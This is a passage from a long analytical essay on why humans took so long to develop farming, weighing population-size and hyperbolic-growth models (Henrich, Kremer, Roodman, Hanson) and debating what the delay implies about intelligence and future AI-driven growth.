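Learning from parents then slows change but leaves the number of people needed the same. The equation works only if children lose nothing, on average, when they copy a parent. If they lose as much as other copiers, the number needed becomes exp[(α/β − ε)/p]. With α/β = 7 and half of all copying from parents, that number rises from 620 people to about 380,000. The simulations by Powell and colleagues, in which people start by copying a parent and may then improve, still found an effect of density. The figures of 620 and 1,670 illustrate how the model works and are not estimates for real skills.

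Researchers remain divided. Henrich and Muthukrishna see a large body of evidence for the power of population size, while *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* calls the theory "highly debated" and lists findings on both sides. It also cites evidence that population size predicts tools better in food-producing societies than among foragers, which makes the theory harder to use as an explanation for the delay before farming. Most likely, population size and contact between groups affect how much technology a society can keep, but among foragers the local environment often matters more, or at least its effect is easier to detect.

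### Losing skills as fast as finding them

People could probably accumulate knowledge long before the delay began. In 2024, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years and compared them with what untrained people and other primates can produce. They concluded that by about 600,000 years ago, some tools took more steps than a person was likely to invent alone. If so, the people at Jebel Irhoud inherited techniques that had built up over generations, and an inability to accumulate knowledge doesn't explain their descendants' slow progress.

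Total population was probably not the whole obstacle. Suppose a quarter of the roughly 6 million people alive just before farming learned any given skill, the share Henrich estimated for Tasmania, and all of them could learn from one another. Under the model, those 1.5 million learners could maintain skills with α/β as high as 14.8, while an isolated population of 1,000 learners could maintain skills only up to about 7.5. On this account, foragers were limited by a lack of contact, because most of them could never meet the most skilled person.

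Groups also struggled to stay in contact. Henrich told Patel, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, that groups naturally drift apart as their languages change and people marry locally. His example is the Dorset, who spread across the Arctic, lost touch with one another and began to lose technology. The Inuit, who had bows, dog sleds and customs that kept their communities connected, later replaced them. Henrich describes the past as a series of expansions and collapses.

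The delay was long enough for populations to lose technologies many times. Tasmanian bone tools took about 4,500 years to dwindle and disappear, and more than 60 such periods fit into the 288,000 years between Jebel Irhoud and the first farms. If most gains were lost this way, that would be consistent with the African record, in which scattered innovations appear and disappear, with lasting progress only later. Andrea Manica's suggestion that African groups came into closer contact about 70,000 years ago would also fit this explanation, although the evidence for it is indirect.

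The objection from the delay assumes that nothing else held back people with modern brains. If Henrich is even partly right, that assumption is false, because people with the same brains can stagnate or progress, depending heavily on how many of them can learn from one another. Individual intelligence still matters, since better learners need fewer people to sustain a skill.

Even if this theory is right, climate still explains when farming began, and a steadier climate may also have helped technology build up by letting more people live close together. Small populations can't be the ultimate cause of slow progress, because they were small partly because they lacked technology. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) describes a feedback in which more people produce more inventions, which then support more people. That process would have been very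 slow at first, when there were only a few scattered foragers.

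## Is a long slow start what accelerating growth looks like?

The feedback between population and technology should produce a long, slow start. A small population grows so slowly that most of its history passes before the change becomes visible. On this view, the delay needs no special cause, such as an ice age or a brain that was still evolving. According to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, economists have usually looked at the slow progress of early humans through theories of growth like this one.

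### Two kinds of growth

In exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same, so each doubling takes as long as the last. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives the example of a virus whose carriers double every week. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so doubling times get shorter.

The table compares two imaginary populations. Both start with 1 million people and reach 16.4 billion about 302,000 years later, after 14 doublings.

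| Doubling | Population after it | Years it takes if growth is exponential | Years it takes if growth is hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 million | 21,570 | 151,000 |
| 2nd | 4 million | 21,570 | 75,500 |
| 3rd | 8 million | 21,570 | 37,750 |
| 5th | 32 million | 21,570 | 9,440 |
| 10th | 1 billion | 21,570 | 295 |
| 14th | 16.4 billion | 21,570 | 18 |

Halfway through, the exponential population has reached 128 million and the hyperbolic one 2 million. After 96 per cent of the time, roughly the share of human history that passed before farming, the exponential population is 11 billion and the hyperbolic one is about 25 million. An observer at almost any date would have thought the hyperbolic population was not growing.

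Roodman, then working for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, uses a simple example to show why an economy might speed up like this. It starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it adds one unit to each input. Twice as many workers with twice the equipment and skills would produce twice as much. Technology has doubled too, and everyone can use the same idea at once, so output doubles again, to 4. The economy can then add four units to each input in the next generation, which triples them from 2 to 6 and multiplies output by nine, to 36. If technology stood still, output would only double in each generation.

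### Kremer's model

The best-known version of this idea is the economist Michael Kremer's model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It assumes that more people have more ideas and that population can grow only if technology improves, as Collins (2013) summarizes it in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*.

Kremer begins with output, which depends on technology, people and land. The amount of land is fixed, so he sets it to 1 and it drops out of the equation:

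Y = A × P^α

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology and *P* is the number of people. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the α in Henrich's model. Because it is below 1, doubling the number of people on the same land less than doubles the output. Income per person, *y*, therefore falls as the population rises:

y = Y/P = A × P^(α−1)

Kremer then assumes a Malthusian economy, one in which better technology produces more people instead of richer people. A new technique raises income for a while, more children survive, and the population grows until income is back at subsistence, *ȳ*. Setting *y* equal to *ȳ* gives the population that a given technology can support:

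P = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, the exponent is 3, and a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, call this the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory and test it by comparing countries. Kremer simplifies it by assuming that population adjusts instantly. This matters little for the Pleistocene, since foragers could fill their land within a millennium or two. Population therefore grew slowly over 100,000 years because people soon reached the limit of what their technology could support and that limit hardly rose, not because they bred slowly.

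The other assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of coming up with something useful however many others there are, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. An idea also costs no more to invent if a million people use it than if ten do. Kremer therefore makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the population:

(1/A) × dA/dt = gP

The constant *g* is the inventiveness of each person. Multiplying this rate by 1/(1−α) gives the growth rate of the population, and multiplying by *P* gives the number of people it gains per year:

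dP/dt = kP², where k = g/(1−α)

The growth is hyperbolic because it is proportional to the square of the population. Doubling the population quadruples the number of people added each year, whereas in exponential growth it would only double that number.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, solves the equation by following 1/*P* instead of *P*. The rate of change of 1/*P* is −(1/P²) × dP/dt, which is simply −*k*. So 1/*P* falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some date *T*:

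1/P = k(T − t), and therefore P = 1/(k(T − t))

At date *T* this formula gives an infinite population, which is impossible. Kremer avoids this in a fuller version of the model, where technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so incomes rise. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children and population growth slows. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) also presents a model in which living standards barely change for thousands of years, even though technology and population are growing, and then rise dramatically.

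### Half of the time remaining

The formula implies that population doubles whenever *T* − *t* halves, so each doubling takes half of the time remaining before *T*.

Kremer's figures give a world population of 1 million in 300,000 BC, close to the date of the Jebel Irhoud fossils. If *T* is about AD 2026, that was some 302,000 years before *T*. In the hyperbolic figures in the table above, the first doubling takes 151,000 years and the second takes 75,500. After fourteen doublings, 302,000/2¹⁴ years are left, or about 18.

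At the start, the world population grows by 1,000,000/302,000, or about 3.3 people a year, which adds up to 83 over a 25-year generation. In the model, the small population is enough to explain this slow growth.

The figures illustrate the shape of the curve, not actual population history. With 12,000 years to go, they give 25 million people, several times the usual estimates for the population just before farming began. Yakovenko also finds that real population growth became hyperbolic only after about 1700.

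The exact halving also depends on how much each invention improves technology. In Kremer's simple model, a given number of inventors improves an advanced technology by the same percentage as a primitive one. He also considers an extreme alternative in which each invention adds a fixed amount, so percentage gains become harder as technology advances. If α is two thirds, each doubling then takes about 37 per cent of the remaining time instead of half. Growth still has a long flat start even under this fairly pessimistic assumption.

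Chance could make the start much longer or shorter. Roodman added random shocks to a model of accelerating economic growth and ran it 20 times from 10,000 BC. In one run the economy exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not by AD 5000. He imagines that in the early case someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and other breakthroughs followed. If growth works like this, there may be no deep reason the delay lasted as long as it did.

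Farming began in both the Old World and the Americas within a few thousand years of the end of the ice age. Under Kremer's model, it should have begun at very different times, because isolated regions with more people advance faster. Accelerating growth can make a long wait for farming unsurprising, but a change in climate better explains why the wait ended in so many places at nearly the same time.

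### The doomsday equation

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the first famous fit of a hyperbolic curve to human history. Kremer points out that they were electrical engineers and had no explicit economic model. They argued that a larger human population might grow faster because people can communicate and work together against nature, whereas biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded.

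Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, explains that they fitted their curve to 24 estimates of past world population. With the constant that Yakovenko quotes from their work, the result is roughly:

P = 180 billion / (2026.9 − t)

where *t* is the year. This is Kremer's formula with numbers filled in. The population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. On the curve, Shendruk writes, the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025, after which the population would become infinite. The three called the date doomsday and set it at Friday, 13 November 2026. They also ran the curve backwards and got about 200,000 people a million years ago.

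The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. The day has now passed with just over 8 billion people alive. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, doubts in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that he ever expected the prediction to come true. Von Foerster wanted people to curb population growth before they reached the planet's limits.

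### What would cleverer people have changed?

Intelligence enters Kremer's model as one influence on *g*, the inventiveness of each person. Kremer describes inventors as people "lucky or smart enough" to have new ideas, and he thinks *g* also varies with economic and political institutions. But all else being equal, cleverer people should have a higher *g*.

Rearranging the formula gives the wait from a population of *P* until date *T*:

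T − t = 1/(kP) = (1 − α)/(gP)

Doubling *g* therefore halves the wait. If each of the million people in the example had produced ideas twice as fast, the wait would have been 151,000 years instead of 302,000. The wait still halves if each invention adds only a fixed amount to technology.

Halving a wait of 302,000 years is a large effect, but nobody could have seen it for most of that time. Suppose two populations of 1 million live on separate, identical planets, and the people on one are twice as inventive.

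| Years since the start | Ordinary population | Twice as inventive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 1.5 million | 3 million |
| 140,000 | 1.9 million | 13.7 million |
| 150,000 | 2 million | 151 million |
| 150,900 | 2 million | 1.5 billion |

For the first 100,000 years, the more inventive people never outnumber the others by more than about 2 to 1, so an observer might reasonably conclude that the extra inventiveness was worth little. After another 50,000 years the ratio is about 75 to 1, and soon after that the comparison hardly makes sense.

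So intelligence can have a large effect even if the delay is very long. The objection from the delay assumes that if intelligence could bring power by itself, it would have done so soon. In Kremer's model, intelligence brings power only after a long time. A critic could answer that a small population held people back. The critic would then be conceding that nothing was wrong with their intelligence, but could still say that intelligence needed enough people to bring power.

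Even a much larger gain in inventiveness would have left a long wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that researchers differ only modestly in brain size and education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. If everyone in the first population had been 100 times as inventive, they would still have waited 3,020 years, or about 120 generations. A factor of 100 is generous, because exceptional researchers today have libraries, laboratories and colleagues that foragers didn't have.

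When *g* is zero in the model, technology never improves, and Kremer notes that the population levels off, as animal populations do when their resources are fixed. Other apes make simple tools but have accumulated few techniques over generations, so their *g* must be close to zero. A species with a tiny but positive *g* would look much like them for a very long time before its technology and population grew far beyond theirs. This is a good reason not to infer the eventual returns to intelligence from the first 200,000 years.

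Kremer's simple model leaves out the loss of skills, which Henrich thinks was common in small groups. Kremer acknowledges that if technology decays, a small enough population could stagnate or decline, although he doubts that this mattered much for the world as a whole. If it did, extra inventiveness could have affected whether growth began at all, as well as how soon.

### Two readings of the same equation

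Kremer keeps *g* constant from a million years ago to the present. His data start with *Homo erectus*, so the arrival of *Homo sapiens* changes nothing in his model. The population still rises from about 125,000 to several billion. Someone sceptical of steep returns to intelligence can conclude that the whole acceleration required no improvement in brains, and that human power came from growing numbers and accumulated knowledge.

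This reading fits the fact that people with much the same innate abilities have lived both as foragers and in industrial cities. But Kremer assumed, rather than showed, that *g* was constant. He himself suggests that biological evolution may have added to population growth before 200 BC, and that inventiveness per person may have risen around 1800. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BC, partly because he thinks that before language a new technique may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants. He dates language to only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, which is hard to reconcile with the genetic evidence, but his point would still hold if the date were earlier. Even if *g* never changed, it would still matter, since nothing would have happened without it.

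The other reading starts from why growth stopped accelerating. In a report on the chance of explosive economic growth, Open Philanthropy argues that for most of the past 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology all increased as output rose. In the late nineteenth century, people began having fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer meant more workers. Capital and technology kept growing, but without labour also rising with output, they were not enough to keep growth accelerating. On this reading, anything that quickly turned wealth into more minds would start the acceleration again.

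AI is the obvious candidate for restarting accelerating growth. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that slower population growth cancelled von Foerster's singularity, and that AI might revive it by letting people use money to create more researchers. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible route to another economic explosion. The historian Ian Morris, interviewed in *Whether deep history says we’re heading for an intelligence explosion*, expects machine intelligence to cause a similar break, although he describes the past as a series of rises and collapses around an upward trend.

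*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that worldwide human research effort was growing by less than 5 per cent a year in 2025. The computing power available for running AI systems was multiplying by about 2.5 each year, and the systems were becoming about ten times more efficient to run. Together these trends could multiply the amount of AI research by 25 each year. At 5 per cent a year, human research effort would take about 66 years to grow that much.

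The two readings are compatible, because the speed of invention in Kremer's model depends only on *gP*, the product of inventiveness per person and population. A million people who are twice as inventive produce as many ideas as 2 million ordinary people. The equation therefore can't be used to tell whether human power came from individual cleverness or from large numbers of people, and AI could in principle increase both.

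The second reading requires AI systems to add to technology as people did. In Kremer's model, an idea improves everyone's technology as soon as someone has it. Roodman points out that real inventions take time to adopt, which would keep growth from becoming infinite but not from becoming very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress will speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less in fields such as drug development, which depends on slow or expensive experiments.

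## Do the data support the growth models?

Growth sped up as the human population became larger, as the growth models predict. But the data don't show that a single smooth law like Kremer's held from the Pleistocene to the present. World population figures before 1500 are mostly educated guesses, and they fit a few separate jumps about as well as a steady acceleration.

### Where the numbers come from

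Kremer took most of his population figures for the years after 1900 from the United Nations, those from 10,000 BC to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and those before 10,000 BC from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. McEvedy and Jones could draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses for the centuries after 200 BC, but before that they had only archaeology and anthropology.

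The series has the least data for the period that matters most to the delay. Between the Jebel Irhoud fossils and the first farms, it has three figures: 1 million people in 300,000 BC, 3.34 million in 25,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC. The figures for the next few thousand years are hardly better supported. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traced Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. McEvedy and Jones were fairly open about sometimes guessing, writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted in Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy).

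Kremer also lists three rival series, which allow a rough check. The table gives world population in millions.

| Date | McEvedy and Jones | Deevey | Durand (midpoint of range) | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 7 | 86.5 | – | – |
| AD 1 | 170 | 133 | 300 | 256 (AD 14) |
| 1000 | 265 | – | 310 | 280 |
| 1500 | 425 | – | 510 | 427 |
| 1750 | 720 | 728 | 770 | 731 |

By 1750 the four population estimates agree to within 7 per cent. At AD 1 the highest is more than twice the lowest, and at 4000 BC Deevey's is 12 times McEvedy and Jones's. Those two series also disagree about whether growth slowed or accelerated after 4000 BC. In Deevey's figures, population grew by 0.07 per cent a year between 8000 and 4000 BC, then by only 0.01 per cent until AD 1. In McEvedy and Jones's, it grew by about 0.01 per cent a year until 4000 BC and by 0.08 per cent after that.

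Estimates of total world output add little independent evidence. DeLong (1998) combined Kremer's population figures with the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person, which went back to 1820. For earlier dates, DeLong inferred income from the population growth rate, as Hanson explains in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). His output series therefore assumes a Malthusian link between income and population growth, as does Kremer's model. Maddison's own later estimates for the period before 1500 rely heavily on McEvedy and Jones, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), so similar curves in several datasets may reflect the same guesses.

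Kremer worried that a theory had influenced the people who compiled the population figures. If McEvedy and Jones had one, he thought, it was that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off, which would make the smooth acceleration he reported harder to detect. This is a reasonable defence of his result, but it also means that nobody can fairly use their figures as evidence for jumps.

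### How much Kremer's fit shows

Kremer found that each extra billion people was associated with an increase of about half a percentage point in annual population growth. In his simplest analysis, population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. But the last few centuries, when population and its growth rate both rose enormously, dominate this analysis. If growth had been slow and constant until 1750 and then jumped once, the same method would still have found a strong link.

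The period between the start of farming and industrialisation is a fairer test, because a smooth growth law predicts that growth kept speeding up during it. Kremer's figures fit this prediction, since he calculates that population grew by 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 and by 0.073 per cent a year from then until 1600.

This doubling depends heavily on one number, the population at AD 1. If we replace McEvedy and Jones's 170 million with Durand's 300 million, growth slowed slightly, from 0.043 per cent a year before AD 1 to 0.037 per cent after. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration in an exchange with Garfinkel, accepted that errors of this kind could invalidate any inference about growth rates in the period.

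Kremer repeated his analysis with the three rival series and again found that growth rose with population. However, all three run to 1950 or later, so they include the modern surge.

### Five regions that the sea cut off

Kremer's other test relies much less on ancient population figures. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island, which is small, so inventions could no longer spread between them. If all five began with the same technology and population density, the largest region had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

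Dividing Kremer's population formula by land area gives a prediction for each region:

1/d = 1/d₀ − k × t × L

Here *d₀* is the number of people per square kilometre when the regions separated, *d* is the number *t* years later and *L* is the land area. Kremer took *d₀* as 0.0307 and *t* as 11,500 years, and chose *k* (0.0335 per billion people) so that the prediction matched the Old World's density in 1500. For the Americas, 1/*d₀* is 32.5 and *k* × *t* × *L* is 14.8, so the predicted density is 1/(32.5 − 14.8), or 0.056 people per square kilometre.

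| Region | Land (million km²) | Predicted people per km² in 1500 | Estimated people per km² in 1500 | Technology in 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 (fitted) | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.056 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.034 | 0.026 | Foraging, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.018 to 0.074 | Foraging, with fewer kinds of tool |
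| Flinders Island | About 0.0007 | – | 0 | Nobody left |

Kremer's text gives Flinders Island 680 square kilometres, although his table gives ten times that. It is the smallest region either way.

In 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. If area made no difference, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24 for four regions and one time in 120 for all five.

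Those odds overstate the strength of the evidence, because a larger landmass also has more kinds of climate and usually more plants and animals that people could domesticate. The ranking might therefore have been the same even if the number of inventors didn't matter, and five cases are too few to separate these explanations. The population densities also fit the ranking less well. Tasmania's may have been higher than Australia's, which Kremer attributes to the desert that covers much of the mainland.

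Flinders Island is an awkward case for Kremer's simple model, which leaves out the loss of skills. The island's population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. If people died out because they lost skills, their extinction supports Henrich's theory more directly than Kremer's.

The numerical predictions are weaker still, and Kremer admits that the calculation needs "heroic assumptions". The Americas had more than six times the predicted density, perhaps because a change in climate brought farming there sooner than the model allows. The Old World figure is so sensitive to *k* that if *k* were 1 per cent higher, the formula would give an infinite population before 1500.

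Even so, the ranking is some of the better evidence for his theory, because it doesn't depend on a guess about the population in 4000 BC. Europeans who arrived after 1500 found cities in Mexico and foragers in Australia, although people had lived in Australia for far longer.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a sequence of growth modes. In each mode, output grows exponentially at a constant rate until a faster mode overtakes it. He dropped Deevey's figures, which he called forty-year-old speculations, and used genetic estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million by about 750,000 BC. He then fitted three modes to 54 estimates of world output.

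| Mode | Time for output to double | Date it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Each mode is over a hundred times faster than the one before. The average error of Hanson's model is 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best simple hyperbola. But his model should fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. The last row is odd because, in the model, the industrial transition is very gradual and the world is still in the middle of it in 2000. The six-year doublings have not appeared since, and world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

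If Hanson is right, growth did not speed up during the delay. At his rate for hunters, a population would grow only about 2.4-fold in the 288,000 years between Jebel Irhoud and the first farms. The geneticists he cites could not rule out constant exponential growth until 10,000 BC.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, kept the continuous acceleration but added chance. Informally, his equation is:

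growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

World output is *y*, *s* is a constant and *δ* allows for a steady gain or loss. The exponent *B* determines how the growth rate changes as output rises. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If it is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, as in Kremer's simple model. Roodman's estimate for the period since 10,000 BC is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which still gives a long, slow start. Without *δ* and the shocks, the growth rate rises by about 46 per cent with each doubling of output, and each doubling takes about 32 per cent of the time left before output becomes infinite, compared with half when *B* is 1.

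Most of the real figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories that the fitted model generates. To see where the model fails, Roodman refitted it to the data before each date and checked where the next figure fell among its forecasts. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. If the model were right, any three given figures would all be that high only about once in a thousand times. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the forecasts. In his Open Philanthropy essay, Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

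Roodman's main series starts in 10,000 BC, when the delay before farming was almost over. Even a perfect fit would therefore have been evidence about later growth, and only indirectly about the delay.

Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. He used population figures up to 1700 to estimate an exponent like Roodman's *B*, which he put between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range is consistent with constant exponential growth (an exponent of 0) but excludes Kremer's value of 1. Roodman replied that any exponent above 0 still means accelerating growth. Garfinkel puts little weight on his estimate because the population figures are so poor.

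Garfinkel also looked at population estimates based on radiocarbon dates. Many show a burst of growth in one region within a few thousand years, which archaeologists often attribute to intensive farming. Christiano objected that the bursts come at different dates in different places, and that growth accelerating continuously but randomly would also produce bursts. He added that a theory with several jumps has more adjustable parameters and fits the period after 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not follow neat exponential curves. Population also grew after 1500 partly because maize and potatoes reached the Old World, which was not the continuation of an ancient trend.

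Yakovenko's finding that growth became hyperbolic only after about 1700 favours Garfinkel's view. Roodman, too, granted in his reply to Garfinkel that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, however, calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with continuous acceleration. Garfinkel has the stronger case about the period between the rise of farming and industrialisation, because the evidence is too poor to establish a steady acceleration, though it is also too poor to rule one out.

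If past growth came in jumps rather than along a smooth curve, a future acceleration is not much less likely. Hanson inferred from the size of past jumps that a new growth mode could begin within a century, with output doubling every one to three weeks. He based this forecast on only a handful of past transitions, which is very little evidence.

### The break since the 1960s

Population growth has clearly not followed the accelerating curve since the 1960s. The growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had fallen by about half by 2020. Under the 1960 doomsday equation, it should have reached 14 per cent by then.

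The failure took decades to show. In 1990 the population was 5.3 billion, above the curve's 4.9 billion. By 2020 the curve had reached 26 billion, more than three times the actual population. A formula can therefore fit 2,000 years of data and predict the next 30 years well, but still fail to predict later growth.

The equation probably looked so good in 1960 partly because of when it was fitted. Gibbs explains that better medicine, sanitation and food production had cut death rates in much of the world, while birth rates remained high. Later, as people became richer, they had fewer children, and growth slowed without the wars and epidemics that had interrupted it before.

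Kremer's fuller model includes this change, but he published it in 1993, 25 years after the slowdown began, so he did not predict its start. He also expected the growth rate to keep falling as incomes rose. It was still 1.8 per cent in the 1980s and has fallen since, as he expected.

The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, the date of the forecast, according to the United Nations' 2024 projections. In a retrospective in *Science*, where the original paper appeared, Birchenall discussed the paper's successes and its final failure. Rocha replied that von Foerster had suggested social, biological or ecological limits would act as a "people-stat", a kind of thermostat for population. So far, parents' choices have slowed growth more than hunger or crowding has.

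### What remains for the delay

Growth certainly sped up between the Pleistocene and the age of farming, and no plausible error in the data would change that conclusion. If only 100,000 people were alive in 300,000 BC, a tenth of Deevey's figure, and 10 million in 10,000 BC, a high estimate that Kremer mentions, growth before farming would have averaged 0.0016 per cent a year. If the population at AD 1 was only 133 million, the lowest figure in the table, growth from 10,000 BC to AD 1 would have averaged 0.026 per cent a year, still 16 times faster.

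This is what we would expect if larger populations produced more ideas and more ideas supported larger populations, and the evidence from isolated regions is consistent with that. But the evidence doesn't show whether the growth rate rose gradually during the delay or stayed flat until farming began. Kremer's smooth law implies that the growth rate rose about 25-fold between 300,000 and 10,000 BC, while Hanson's account implies that it didn't change. We can't tell which is right from three rough population estimates. Garfinkel suspects that human evolution and changes in climate explain most of the ups and downs in forager populations. If so, neither curve describes the period well.

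If growth came in jumps, the long wait before farming needs a separate explanation, which it would not need under a smooth law. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. In either case, population still affects the length of the wait. If greater inventiveness doubled the growth rate, a population would reach a fixed threshold in half the time, so inventiveness could matter as much as it does in Kremer's model. But if farming required a steadier climate, more inventive foragers would also have had to wait for one.

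## Does the delay show that intelligence alone gives little power?

The delay shows that people with modern brains had little of today's power until they had accumulated far more knowledge, but not that intelligence adds little once that knowledge exists. Those who doubt that greater intelligence brings much greater power are right that a human mind achieves little by itself, but prehistory alone can't establish that AI will gain power slowly.

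### Alice and Bob

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answers the argument from dominance by imagining Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Grace grants that much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but says it was the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them.

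Bob also gets more help from other people. The most coordination Alice sees might be an occasional gathering where several tribes trade, while Bob has banks, instant messaging and the internet. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* likewise treats institutions that coordinate people's knowledge and decisions as a kind of technology.

Grace concludes that human-level intelligence by itself gets its owner "nearly nothing", or "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". The delay makes this hard to dismiss. If about 1 million people were born in each generation, some 11.5 billion were born between the time of the Jebel Irhoud fossils and the first farms. If one in a million was a genius, there were about 11,500 geniuses. Many would have died in childhood, but thousands must have grown up, and none of them founded a city or invented a lasting system of writing.

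Grace also doesn't think that geniuses have an overwhelming advantage today. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The extra income buys them a larger share of their society's technology, but not better technology than everyone else has. But income is a weak measure of what intelligence can do. By Grace's own account, discoveries spread, so much of what a genius contributes benefits other people.

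Grace's example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is more persuasive. The project took 100,000 people several years, even though they included John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability. Grace infers that nobody should expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to produce better weapons than such a project. Expecting this would confuse what one person can do with what a society can do.

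### Brains or technology?

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding (2020) argues against the analogy that AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees beat people at some mental tasks, including tests of working memory. He thinks today's gap in power rests on two things chimpanzees lack: symbolic language, with the science people have built on it, and technology that each generation improves. He calls these "zero-to-one" differences, because a future machine could improve on human physics but could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

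The delay is central to his argument. He places both leaps between early humans and today's humans, because early humans could presumably have learned mathematics but had nobody to teach them. Comparing a chimpanzee with a person living today therefore can't show what a better brain in a single machine would achieve.

Vinding is right about the comparison, but the idea of an unrepeatable step is less convincing. He says that the leap unfolded gradually and is still accelerating, which makes it sound more like a gradual process than a single step. The stone tools that Paige and Perreault studied also suggest that people had begun to build on inherited techniques by 600,000 years ago, well before the Jebel Irhoud fossils. If so, most of the growth in human power came after the step from zero to one. Alice already has language and inherited tools, yet the gap between her and Bob is still enormous.

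Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also trace human power to technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines power as the ability to modify one's environment and argues that it matters more than intelligence for judging AI's effects. They doubt that anyone can define intelligence well enough to rank different species on a single scale. They see few biological differences between ancestral and modern humans, so they attribute the difference in power to knowledge and tools. In their view, people who can alter the planet's climate are, in a sense, already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

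The AI researcher François Chollet published a sceptical essay in 2017 about the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI that can design AI improves itself again and again. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he objects that this idea relies on an unstated definition of intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation. He thinks intelligence arises from a brain, a body and an environment together. On that view, a better brain in the same surroundings would soon run into other limits. The people of Jebel Irhoud may have been in that position, but Chollet's definition doesn't settle how much a better brain would add in richer surroundings, such as Bob's.

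One reply to all of them is that geniuses and average people have nearly identical brains, so their similar lives are weak evidence about the effects of a much larger gap in intelligence. Grace and Vinding respond with evidence from chess. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, Vinding puts a beginner at about 300, the best human ever at 2,882 and the best possible player at about 3,600. The gap between the beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and the best possible player. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion.

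The chess example has two weaknesses. First, champions have studied for years and learned from centuries of recorded games, so much of the range in ratings reflects knowledge and practice rather than innate ability. Second, the gap at the top is small on the rating scale, but a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games. If power depends on who wins, a modest lead in ability could matter a great deal.

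### The stranded explorers

Henrich collects cases of European explorers who became stranded in places where foragers lived well. These cases are the main evidence that intelligent people achieve little without knowledge passed down from earlier generations.

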